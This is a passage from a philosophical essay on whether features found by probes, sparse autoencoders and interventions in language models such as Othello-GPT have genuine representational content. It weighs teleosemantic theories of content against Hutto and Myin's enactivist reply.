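A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task by itself, rather than because the regularity is in the model. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag the same in every sentence. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising which word has which tag. Its selectivity is its accuracy on real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

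On the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on a nonsense control task. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored slightly higher on the real task, at 97.3%, but it also scored 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was 4.5 points.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so there is no reason to penalise probes that are good at it. They argued that the most accurate probe is always best, because it gives the closest estimate of the mutual information. This is fair if the aim is to measure information, but a weaker probe may reveal more about how a model arranges that information.

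Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to the shortcuts a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Success was more common for states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes did better than this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

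If the rain probe passed a test like this, the researcher could be more confident that the activations covary with rain and that the probe didn't create the pattern, but this would still be evidence only of covariation.

### Features in random networks

Covariation is also surprisingly easy to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran sparse autoencoders on transformers that had learned nothing. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and the ones in this study were Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Some versions had their weights from before training, and others had their trained weights replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, the researchers also fed a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent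 input.

The researchers trained autoencoders on the trained and random versions of each model and sampled 100 directions from each autoencoder. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, described each direction and then used the description to judge where the direction was active. In the largest model they tested, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions, while the control was close to chance. The scores for the two versions were further apart in the smallest model.

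One direction in an untrained network was active on the word "trainers". The passages that activated it most were about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes. Llama's description began with "Nouns denoting people who train others", which doesn't fit the shoes. Such directions are possible because even a random network responds to the same word in a similar way each time. This one carries information in Hutto and Myin's sense, since its activity reliably covaries with a word. If such covariation is enough for content, then an untrained network has content too.

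In a similar test, Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and instead fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their directions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 for how well single directions picked out known concepts, compared with 0.72.

None of this means that trained models contain only word detectors, as Heap and colleagues say explicitly. They measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, whereas most directions in the random versions were active on only one or a few tokens. Some directions in trained models responded to many different words that fitted a single description.

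Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, compared a model's vectors for country names, such as "France", with its vectors for descriptions, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". They did this separately for each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. In 91.5% of the heads in Llama 3 8B, country names were closer to descriptions of the same country than to descriptions of other countries.

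A feature in a trained network may track something much more abstract than a word. This is a good reason to think that training matters. Covariation alone doesn't give a state content, but perhaps what the state was selected to do can. Tracking something abstract isn't enough, since a thermometer that responded to the average temperature of a whole country would do that without representing anything.

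### Co-occurrence in the training data

Training doesn't produce linear structure for every fact that a model can recall. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the reason in the training text. They studied 25 relations, such as that between a country and its capital. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a single linear map:

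*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

In "Miles Davis plays the", *s* is the vector for Miles Davis in a middle layer, and *o* is the final vector from which the model produces "trumpet". If the same *W* and *b* also work for other musicians, the relation is linear in the model. To test such a map, the researchers used it to edit the subject's vector and counted how often the model then gave another example's answer, such as "guitar".

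They then counted how often the subject and object of each relation appeared together in the pre-training data. The average count correlated strongly with the quality of the map (*r* = 0.82). Counts of subjects alone (0.66) or objects alone (0.59) correlated less strongly. Maps were nearly perfect once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, where the researchers could check, it didn't matter when in training the pairs reached that number. Linearity and accuracy usually went together, but the relation between stars and their constellations was an exception. OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the linear map worked in only 44% of cases. Those pairs had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

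Three models are too few to establish exact thresholds, and the result is a correlation. Still, it is a problem for anyone who hopes that linear structure is a sign of content. The researchers counted a pair whenever both names appeared in the same stretch of text, whatever the text said about them. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" each add one to the count. The count is a reasonable substitute for counting statements of the fact, because names that often appear together usually do stand in the relation. But if the training data had named Lyon as the capital thousands of times, then on the same explanation we should expect an equally good linear map from France to Lyon.

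The constellations pose another problem, because if the model's correct answers about them are evidence of content at all, they are evidence that content can exist without a good linear map.

### Other explanations of linearity

Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows why some properties are linear in some layers of some models and not in others. One possible explanation is co-occurrence. Another is that networks tend to retrieve information in ways that take little computation, an idea the survey calls largely speculative. Mathematical arguments that next-token training encourages linear structure apply only to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network.

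Saurez and colleagues offer an explanation based on the transformer's architecture. A transformer scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the final activations, and its attention heads also pass information on through weighted sums. They call a property communicable if it recurs in different contexts and such a weighted sum can recover it. They prove that every communicable property occupies the same subspace, such as a single direction, in all contexts. Their reasoning is that if the readout is *w* · *h*, changing *h* at right angles to *w* leaves the readout the same, so only the component of *h* along *w* affects the readout.

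The theorem is correct, but the definition of "communicable" already assumes that a linear readout works. The theorem therefore explains why a property that a model reads linearly has a stable direction, but not why the model reads that property.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small transformer to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. In some runs, the network reached about 95% accuracy while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In others, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded. So a nonlinear output layer allows linear structure but doesn't require it. The network could do the task either way, and it would be odd to say that its states were about numbers only in the runs where the probe worked.

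Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, distinguish which concepts a network encodes from the geometry it uses to encode them, and they study the geometry. A plain sum of directions for 2, 1 and 7 is the same whatever order the numbers come in, so they propose that networks bind each item to a role, such as "first" or "subject", before adding up the results. They tested this on short number sequences and on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", because they could be fairly confident in advance about what a network would encode.

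All the explanations of linearity are also about geometry. They could show why the rain feature is a direction rather than a circle or a tangle, just as a history of printing could show why the letters in a book run in straight lines. That is a fact about the vehicle rather than its content, if the direction is a vehicle at all. Linearity does make the score easy for later layers to use, since they begin by taking weighted sums of the activations. But a model may also contain linearly decodable information that no later layer uses.

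## Does a feature gain content when the network uses it?

If no later layer of a network uses the rain direction, its score is like the rings of a tree, which match the tree's age but aren't used by the tree. Many philosophers hold that a state represents something only if the system that contains it uses the information the state carries. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives as one reason that almost everything correlates with something else, so without a further condition almost everything would be a representation. A printed map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory. A driver who steers by the map uses only the information about streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

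Requiring use also breaks the symmetry of covariation. The rain score and the passage carry the same amount of information about each other, but the network uses the score to respond to the passage, not the other way round.

Baker and colleagues add an intermediate stage, usability. A brain area might hold information in a form that a simple decoder could read, but if no connections carry it to other areas, it doesn't affect the animal's behaviour. They also discuss how misrepresentation might arise at this stage. Suppose some cells respond both to faces and to objects that look like faces. We can call the response to such an object a misrepresentation if we assume that the animal needs to detect faces in particular, but the correlation alone doesn't establish that need or make the response an error.

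### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding worked out how to test for use in language models. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
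- **Misrepresentation:** an activation vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

She draws these from existing theories of representation and doesn't claim that they are a complete theory. Her contribution is a test for each.

The test for information is whether a probe can predict the property on new inputs. To test for use, a researcher removes the information from an activation vector, leaves the rest of the vector alone and checks whether the output gets worse. But nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the vector. Harding's solution is to let successful probes stand in for the later layers, with a preference for small and linear ones. An edit *a* removes information about the property if, for every such probe *g*:

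*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*))

*H* is the uncertainty in the probe's prediction. If the probe gives rain a probability of 0.95 before the edit and 0.5 after it, the uncertainty rises from 0.29 bits to 1 bit.

The same vector also carries information about many other properties. Harding's control condition therefore requires that probes for those properties make almost the same predictions after the edit as before.

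In the revised version of the paper, Harding adds that the output must get worse in an expected way. Suppose a model is choosing the verb after "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the probabilities instead become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the edit has damaged something else.

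To illustrate the test for misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT has wrongly classified "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activations until the probes predict "noun", again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

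### Removing a direction without removing its neighbours

A popular way to remove information is iterative null-space projection. A researcher trains a linear probe for a property, deletes the component of each activation vector that the probe reads, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats until linear probes fail. Harding points out that a nonlinear probe may still succeed, so later layers may still have access to the property if they read it nonlinearly.

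The method can also break the control condition. Suppose *h* is (3, 4), the direction for "describes rain" is (1, 0) and the direction for "contains a rain word" is (0.6, 0.8). The two scores are 3 and 5. Deleting the first component turns *h* into (0, 4), which lowers the rain score to 0 and the rain-word score to 3.2. If the model's predictions then get worse, either change could be responsible. This problem disappears only when the directions are at right angles, and a network that tracks more properties than *h* has entries can't keep all their directions at right angles. So the method can't separate the content a researcher has in mind from other content confounded with it.

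Researchers can avoid deleting anything by copying in the activation vector from a second input, such as a matching passage about sunshine. But this tests representation only if the second vector represents its own passage correctly, and Harding notes that nothing about the inputs guarantees that it does. She also accepts that two properties may be so closely correlated in the training data that there is no fact about which one the activations represent.

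### Which outputs count as better?

Harding's tests for use and misrepresentation require a measure of good output, which the researcher chooses. Harding deliberately stipulates the task to set aside the question of whether a model's states have meaning independently of interpreters.

The choice of task matters for the newspaper that falsely reports rain in Cairo. Suppose a researcher takes the correct label to be "no rain" and lowers the rain score to match. If the task is to predict the newspaper's next word, the output will probably get worse, because the article goes on to describe wet streets, and by this standard the high score was not a misrepresentation. If the task is to answer correctly whether it rained in Cairo, lowering the score might improve the output. If it does, the high score was a misrepresentation. Harding's test can show whether a score is an error relative to a given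 task, but not which task to use.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies her criteria to a network that compares faces. One internal variable depends on whether two faces show the same expression. If part of a network treats two different inputs as the same and the network gives the wrong answer, it seems natural to say that this part has misrepresented them. But the example assumes that the input variables represent faces. That is reasonable for explaining how a network computes its answer, but the hard problem of content applies to the inputs too.

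### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiments on use involve the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can change many tiles, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which tile.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each tile on which a player can place a disc. The training data contained only sequences of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training, the model's most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on championship games had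 an error rate of 5.17%.

To check whether the model had memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the new version still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on the full range of games. Yetman takes this as strong evidence that the model was not a look-up table, which can only return stored answers.

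The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each tile was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27–29% error rate for an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the seventh layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe might be computing the board state on its own. The high error rate for the untrained network is evidence against this but doesn't rule it out, because training might have made the moves easier for a probe to process.

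The interventions were better evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a board with one tile changed, then let the model continue. They took the model's *N* most probable moves, where *N* was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted as errors the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. In 1,000 positions that legal play could reach, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In 1,000 positions that legal play could not reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59.

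Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes had failed only because of their labels, since they succeeded once "black" and "white" became "mine" and "yours". Some of the model's attention heads also attended only to one player's moves, which fits this way of dividing up the board. Editing a tile now took one addition at each layer:

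*h*′ = *h* + *αd*

Here *d* is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at a particular tile, and *α* sets the size of the change. The average numbers of errors were:

| Edit | No intervention | Nonlinear method | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The researchers also found directions for whether the latest move had flipped a tile. Subtracting such a direction reduced the average error from 1.69 to 0.49, so the model used this information too.

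The board directions don't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. By then, most of the remaining empty tiles may be legal moves, so a simpler calculation could find them. But editing the board still changed the predictions in end games, with an average error of 0.112. The model therefore seems to use the board directions even when it has another way to find the correct moves.

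Later studies found similar structure in other networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes work by Hazineh and colleagues, who found linear board directions in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and stronger ones in deeper models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board and that their features were very similar.

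*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares Othello-GPT to a listener outside your window that hears your Othello moves and begins to call out legal ones. You look outside and find a grid of two kinds of seeds that matches your board. If you swapped one seed for the other kind and the calls changed to fit the new arrangement, you would have good reason to think the listener was using the seeds to keep track of the game.

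### Probes for truth

Other researchers have looked for a direction that tracks whether a statement is true. Yetman describes an experiment by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who trained probes on activations from LLaMA 30B as it processed six sets of true and false statements. The probes were between 72.2% and 97.3% accurate, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, sometimes to below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other property that correlated with truth in the training examples.

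One such property might be how often the words in a statement appear together. A probe for this would correctly score "Paris is in France" high and "Paris is in Japan" low, but it would also wrongly score "Paris is not in France" high.

Yetman replies that even if the activations directly track some other property, they still carry information about truth when that property is correlated with truth. In the same way, cells in the visual cortex respond directly to patterns on the retina, but the brain uses their activity as information about objects. This is a good defence of the claim that the activations carry information about truth, but it doesn't show whether they represent truth or the other property.

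In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes on statements together with their opposites, so that a probe couldn't succeed by ignoring the word "not". They also found that the direction didn't merely track how probable a piece of text was. They then gave LLaMA models a list of statements marked true or false, followed by an unmarked one. Adding the direction to the activations over the unmarked statement made the models more likely to mark a false statement as true, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Directions calculated from the difference between the average activations for true and false statements had larger effects than directions from ordinary probes that were about as accurate. Two directions can therefore predict a property equally well but affect the model's output by different amounts.

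These interventions answer much of Levinstein and Herrmann's objection. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they used simple, uncontroversial statements, which makes it hard to separate being true from being commonly believed. Even a perfect match with truth would not give the score a truth condition of its own. It would have one only if a high score meant something like "this statement is true", so that a high score on a false statement would be an error.

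### What an intervention leaves open

An enactivist can accept all these results. An intervention shows that a state affects the output, and a state without content can do that too. A heavy bag on a car seat closes the seat switch and sets off the seat-belt alarm. The weight, the switch and the wiring explain the alarm, so we don't need to say that the switch falsely represents a passenger. Similarly, changing a tile from "yours" to "mine" puts Othello-GPT into a state that normally occurs with a different board, and the later layers produce the moves that normally follow.

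Harding could point out that these edits pass her test for misrepresentation. After an edit, the activations no longer match the actual game and the model predicts illegal moves. Undoing the edit makes the predictions legal again. But we call those predictions worse because of the task, and the enactivist can agree that they are worse at the task without agreeing that any internal state is false.

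When Li and colleagues edited a tile at one layer, the next layer sometimes changed it back, so they had to repeat the edit at later layers. The later layers also receive information from earlier moves, which the edit didn't change, and they calculate the tile again from that. A defender of content might see this as the network correcting its own mistake, but a sprung door also closes again after a push, and that doesn't make its open position a mistake.

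The enactivist reply shows that causal use isn't enough for content, but it leaves open whether the tile directions have content. A state with content would also have causes and effects, so the interventions would give the same results whether or not the directions have it. The disagreement is about whether "this state represents the tile as mine" adds anything to "this state normally occurs when the tile is mine, and has certain effects". Both descriptions lead to the same predictions about what the network will do, and they differ only on whether the state is false when it occurs and the tile isn't "mine".

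Hutto and Myin treat brain activity in the same way. They accept that brains matter and that particular neural states respond to particular things. In their view, evolution and learning shape a brain to respond to things that covary with its surroundings, and these responses help to steer the animal. For example, a rat's place cells fire when it is in particular locations. An enactivist can accept that disturbing these cells might make the rat lose its way, without supposing that any cell represents the rat's location. Learning, on this view, changes how the brain responds rather than storing descriptions of the world.

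Pierre Beckmann, Guillaume Köstner and Inês Hipólito extended this kind of thinking to deep learning in *An Alternative to Cognitivism* (2023). They reject the idea that artificial networks encode representations of external things. They think it depends on treating the entities in scientific theories as what the world is really made of, which a brain or network then copies inside itself. They propose instead "computational phenomenology", which relates the mechanisms of trained networks to descriptions of first-person experience. This could suggest new ways to think about what networks do, but it is harder to see how it would help a researcher predict the effect of changing one tile in Othello-GPT. The researcher would still need to know which direction corresponds to which tile, whether or not that relation is called representation.

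### Representation without misrepresentation

Yetman defends representations in language models without requiring that they be able to misrepresent. An internal state represents something if it meets four conditions:

- It carries information about that thing.
- The system is able to exploit the information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to that thing, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
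- The state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman says these conditions are jointly sufficient, but not that they are all necessary. The tile directions in Othello-GPT meet them, since probes can read the board from them, the model predicts legal moves in games unlike those it trained on, and editing the directions changes its predictions in the right way. Unlike Harding's criteria, the conditions don't refer to one particular task. Yetman thinks this makes the representation more useful in explanations, just as having a map of Toronto explains how someone can get from any part of the city to any other.

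Harding included misrepresentation partly because it could explain a system's failures. Yetman replies that misrepresentation and failure are too weakly linked. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that shows only the highways correctly. Whether a representation leads to success depends on its accuracy and on how the system uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann also omit the criterion from their later *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), calling it redundant for their purposes.

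Yetman's examples show that inaccuracy and failure don't always occur together, but not that something could be a representation without being capable of inaccuracy. The map that is right only about the highways is a counterexample to Harding because the rest of it is wrong, so the map must have accuracy conditions. The second condition has a similar problem. Yetman explains that a system exploits information when its behaviour can depend on the state "in a content-relevant way", as when a driver uses a map to navigate rather than to mop up milk. This assumes that the state already has content.

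Without that assumption, the car's seat switch seems to meet the conditions, since it carries information about passengers and helps cause an alarm that works for many different people. Yetman could accept this or reply that the alarm's behaviour isn't robust enough. Either way, the conditions don't specify how the world must be for a state to be accurate. Yetman explicitly leaves aside what fixes the content of a model's representations, and whether they are about the world or only about text. The account therefore gives good reasons to think networks use internal stand-ins for the things they deal with, but it doesn't answer Hutto and Myin.

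### Content as a gloss

Some philosophers think that the content researchers attribute to internal states isn't a further fact about those states. Frances Egan defends such a view in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014). According to her, a computational theory describes which mathematical function a mechanism computes and how. When scientists add that the mechanism represents edges or distances, they give a "gloss" that shows how the computation helps the organism do what they want to explain. The best gloss depends partly on the scientists' interests.

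On this view, the label "rain" is useful if it helps people follow what the network does, and a researcher studying vocabulary may reasonably prefer "rain words". Neither label has to identify the feature's one true content. Part of the hard problem remains, though, because Egan holds that computational states represent numbers or other mathematical objects, and Hutto and Myin could ask what natural facts make that so.

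A gloss also fits well with Williams and colleagues' suggestion that different ways of dividing a network into parts may suit different purposes, such as predicting the network's behaviour or controlling it. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes find different features, so one might find a single rain direction where a larger one finds separate directions for drizzle and storms. Many researchers regard this variation as a problem because they expect the network to have one correct set of features.

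Most explanations that cite features still hold if features have no content. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models, to ten times its normal maximum activation value. The model began to mention the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't, and described itself as the bridge. A researcher can explain this by saying that the feature normally responds to text about the bridge and makes such text more likely in the output. This explanation doesn't assume that the feature misrepresented anything.

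Content is harder to do without when researchers want to say that a model failed because one of its internal states was wrong. An enactivist can say only that the state occurred without what it usually occurs with, and that a bad output followed. On Egan's view, calling the state "wrong" may be helpful to someone with a particular purpose. Harding can say that the state misrepresented something relative to a task, but only after someone has chosen the task. If a high rain score can be wrong regardless of anyone's purposes, the standard it fails to meet must come from the network itself or the process that produced it.

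## How does teleosemantics try to supply truth conditions, and what do Hutto and Myin reply?

Teleosemantics looks for such a standard in the history of living things. Natural selection kept some parts of animals and eliminated others because of what those parts did, so a part can fail by a standard that no observer chose. On a teleosemantic theory, standards of this kind supply the truth or accuracy conditions of an animal's inner states. Hutto and Myin agree that this is the most promising natural theory of content, and they adopt most of it, denying only that what it explains is content.

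### Functions and failure

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, and the sound made no difference. Pumping blood is therefore the heart's selected-effects function, the past effect that explains why hearts persist.

An item can have a function that it doesn't perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joe, whose damaged pineal gland cannot secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still its function, because that is what earlier pineal glands did for Joe's ancestors. An item can also lose a function its ancestors had. Penguins' flippers descend from limbs that helped earlier birds to fly, but flight is no longer the flippers' function, so some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines function.

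This standard is purely descriptive. Joe's gland "should" secrete melatonin only in the sense that doing so explains why such glands exist. Most defenders of teleosemantics add that trial-and-error learning and the spread of customs are also forms of selection, so an item can acquire a function within one lifetime.

The usual example in this debate is a frog whose visual system sends a signal that makes it snap when something small and dark moves across its field of view. Selection favoured this mechanism because it fed frogs. Suppose someone flicks a lead pellet past a frog, and the frog swallows it. The signal still correlates with small, dark, moving things, but the mechanism has failed to supply food, which is why it exists. In a laboratory where frogs met only pellets, the signal would covary perfectly with pellets, but the mechanism would still fail to supply food every time a frog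 snapped.

Mann and Pain, who defend Millikan's version of teleosemantics, discuss a frog that snaps at a shadow and conclude that its signal is false. We need to know the signal's content to judge whether it is false, and defenders of teleosemantics disagree about what that content is.

### Four versions of the theory

Millikan's version depends on what the user of a signal needs. On her theory, a representation always passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, for example, nearby beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger at that time and place, and otherwise it wastes energy. So each slap corresponds to danger at the time and place of the slap. Millikan calls this pairing of signals with states of affairs a mapping rule. A signal's content is the state of affairs the rule pairs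 with it, and the signal is false if that state of affairs isn't the case.

In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that moves the tongue is the consumer. That mechanism did its job in the past when the signal coincided with food. The signal therefore means something like "there is frog food here now", and the pellet makes it false.

Frogs needed other things too, such as oxygen, prey free of infection and no hungry crow nearby. If the signal's content included all of these, it would be absurdly detailed. Oxygen is easy to exclude, because a frog needs it whether or not the signal occurs. Infections and crows are harder to exclude, but Millikan replies that they could enter the content only if the frog's visual system were sensitive to signs of them, and it isn't. This seems right, but it means that the user's needs alone don't settle the content.

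Karen Neander's version of teleosemantics starts from the system that produces the signal. A sensory system has the function of responding to certain things, and selection can favour a response only to something the system can detect. A frog's eye detects size, darkness and movement, but not nutritional value. On Neander's theory, the frog's signal means that something small, dark and moving is there, so an inedible pellet that fits this description makes it true. Errors are still possible. For example, damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, can make a frog snap at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

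The eye also responds to the light that a fly reflects, so Neander must explain why the signal isn't about light. She argues that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the fly, and not the other way round.

On Dretske's version, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In his sense of the word, a state can indicate something only if that thing is there, so indication can't be false. But a state can fail to perform its function, which makes error possible. In a visual hallucination, to use Miłkowski's example, activity in the visual pathway has the function of indicating what is in view but occurs when nothing in view corresponds to it. Its function still determines what it would indicate if it worked, so it still has content.

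Dretske used ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets to show why it can be hard to determine content from function. The magnets normally direct the bacteria down into low-oxygen sediment, where they can live, but a bar magnet held nearby can lead them upward to their deaths. This is an error if the internal magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. In 1986 Dretske concluded that determinate content requires learning. If an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, its state can't be said to indicate only a fixed list of cues. This implies that unlearned perception has no determinate content, and Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

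In his version of teleosemantics, Nicholas Shea asks which relations between an organism's inner states and its surroundings explain its success at a task. These relations may be correlations or matches of structure. The organism must produce the task's outcome in response to different inputs and in varied conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this condition, but one that also responds to light barely meets it. Selection, learning or a contribution to survival must also have stabilised the outcome.

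The four versions treat the pellet differently:

| Version | What fixes the content | Content of the frog's signal | Is the pellet an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | What the signal's user needs | Frog food is here | Yes |
| Neander | What selection favoured responding to | Something small, dark and moving is here | No |
| Dretske (1986) | What learning recruited the state to indicate | Nothing determinate, if the response is innate | No definite answer |
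| Shea | Which relations explain success at the task | Probably food, as for Millikan | Probably |

### Targets without content

Hutto and Myin accept that selection explains why a frog's behaviour is directed at certain things, and how that behaviour can fail. But they argue, in a passage of *Radicalizing Enactivism* that Mann and Pain quote, that the frog's states may have only the function of guiding its responses. In their view, it doesn't follow that those states have the function of "saying that 'things stand thus and so'".

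Hutto, in *Truly Enactive Emotion*, connects this with the philosopher William Ramsey's demand that anything we call a representation meet a job description, which means it has to function as a representation in the system that contains it. A state that guides behaviour has a job, but perhaps not the job of representing. A heart that stops pumping fails to do what it was selected to do, but nobody thinks it is mistaken about anything. Hutto and Myin state the general point: "Biological normativity does not equate to norms of truth or accuracy."

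Hutto and Myin take another argument from Fodor. Suppose that in a frog's habitat all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Then "the frog eats flies" and "the frog eats small dark moving things" describe the same meals, and if one habit helped the frog survive, so did the other. They quote Fodor's remark that what matters to Darwin is the number of flies, and "not what description you eat them under".

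Hutto and Myin think that content depends on how an object is described. Someone can believe that Mark Twain is dead without believing that Sam Clemens is, although Twain and Clemens were the same man. A belief presents its object in a particular way, and philosophers call this feature intensionality (with an "s"). According to Hutto and Myin, biology cannot specify the "guise" under which a state represents its object.

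One response is to combine the descriptions, so that the signal is about something that is small, dark, moving, nutritious and a fly. Hutto and Myin allow that this might assign contents in a principled way. But they argue that content that depends on the history of a frog's ancestors can't cause its tongue to move. At best, such content helps explain why frogs have the mechanism, not how it works. They add that being able to assign a content doesn't show that any explanation needs one.

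Hutto and Myin therefore keep the history of selection and drop the content. They call the resulting theory teleosemiotics and the directedness it explains Ur-intentionality. On their view, the frog targets flies without representing them as flies or as anything else. Correspondences between its states and its surroundings explain why it succeeds more often than it would by chance. Flies may look a certain way to the frog, but Hutto and Myin deny that looking a certain way involves content. They also don't think the frog is a simple stimulus-response machine. They cite Fermín Fulda, who argues in work on bacteria that living things can adapt flexibly to their circumstances without representing them.

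Hutto applies the same idea to emotions. The philosopher Jesse Prinz held that sadness represents loss, because evolution or learning set it up to detect loss. But alcohol or music can make people sad when they haven't lost anything. Prinz can say that their sadness misrepresents their situation. On Hutto's version, the sadness is still directed at loss and is still a response to the wrong thing, but it isn't false.

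### When does a failure count as falsehood?

Millikan's theory avoids the heart objection, which is a good one against any theory that counts a state as false whenever something malfunctions. A heart doesn't carry a signal from a producer to a consumer, so on her theory it isn't a candidate for content. Nor does the theory equate falsehood with malfunction. When a healthy frog snaps at the pellet, its eye is working normally, but the signal is false. If a faulty eye fires at random while a fly happens to be there, the signal is true by luck. Mann and Pain count this as a strength, because a theory of content should explain accidental truth as well as error. The theory also separates truth from success, since a frog can receive a true signal and miss the fly.

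Mann and Pain also object to the idea that teleosemantics simply adds a function to a correlation, though they allow that this may describe Dretske's and Neander's theories. On Millikan's theory, the eye and the tongue evolved to work together, and this sets a standard of correspondence that a particular signal can fail to meet, whereas no such standard applies to smoke.

An enactivist can reply with the example of insulin. The pancreas releases it when blood sugar rises, and muscle and fat cells respond by taking up sugar. The producer and the consumers evolved together, and the response helps only if blood sugar is high. Releasing insulin when blood sugar is already low can be dangerous. Millikan's theory seems to imply that insulin released then falsely represents blood sugar as high, but it is at least as natural to say that the pancreas released it at the wrong time.

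Some defenders accept results like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing has representations. Tyler Burge objects that attributing representations to plants and bacteria explains nothing. Other defenders restrict the theory. Peter Schulte requires a sensory system with constancy mechanisms, such as those that keep an object's apparent size stable as its distance changes. Patrick Butlin requires a consumer in which one process generates behaviour and another adjusts it to the conditions. These proposals may exclude insulin, but they don't explain why a failed correspondence in the remaining systems should count as a falsehood.

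Another problem is identifying the consumers. In a study of signalling within the brain, Rosa Cao concluded that a single neuron could receive hardly any content, perhaps no more than "I'm active!" Hutto and Myin agree and extend her conclusion to all neural activity. But Cao thinks that whole organisms do use semantic information, so her analysis doesn't support denying content to the frog.

Mann and Pain reply to all such doubts by asking what more a truth condition requires. The philosopher Michael Rescorla says that the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks a functional correspondence is enough for a truth condition. Millikan answers that Rescorla never says what a truth condition is, so it is unclear what her theory would have to explain.

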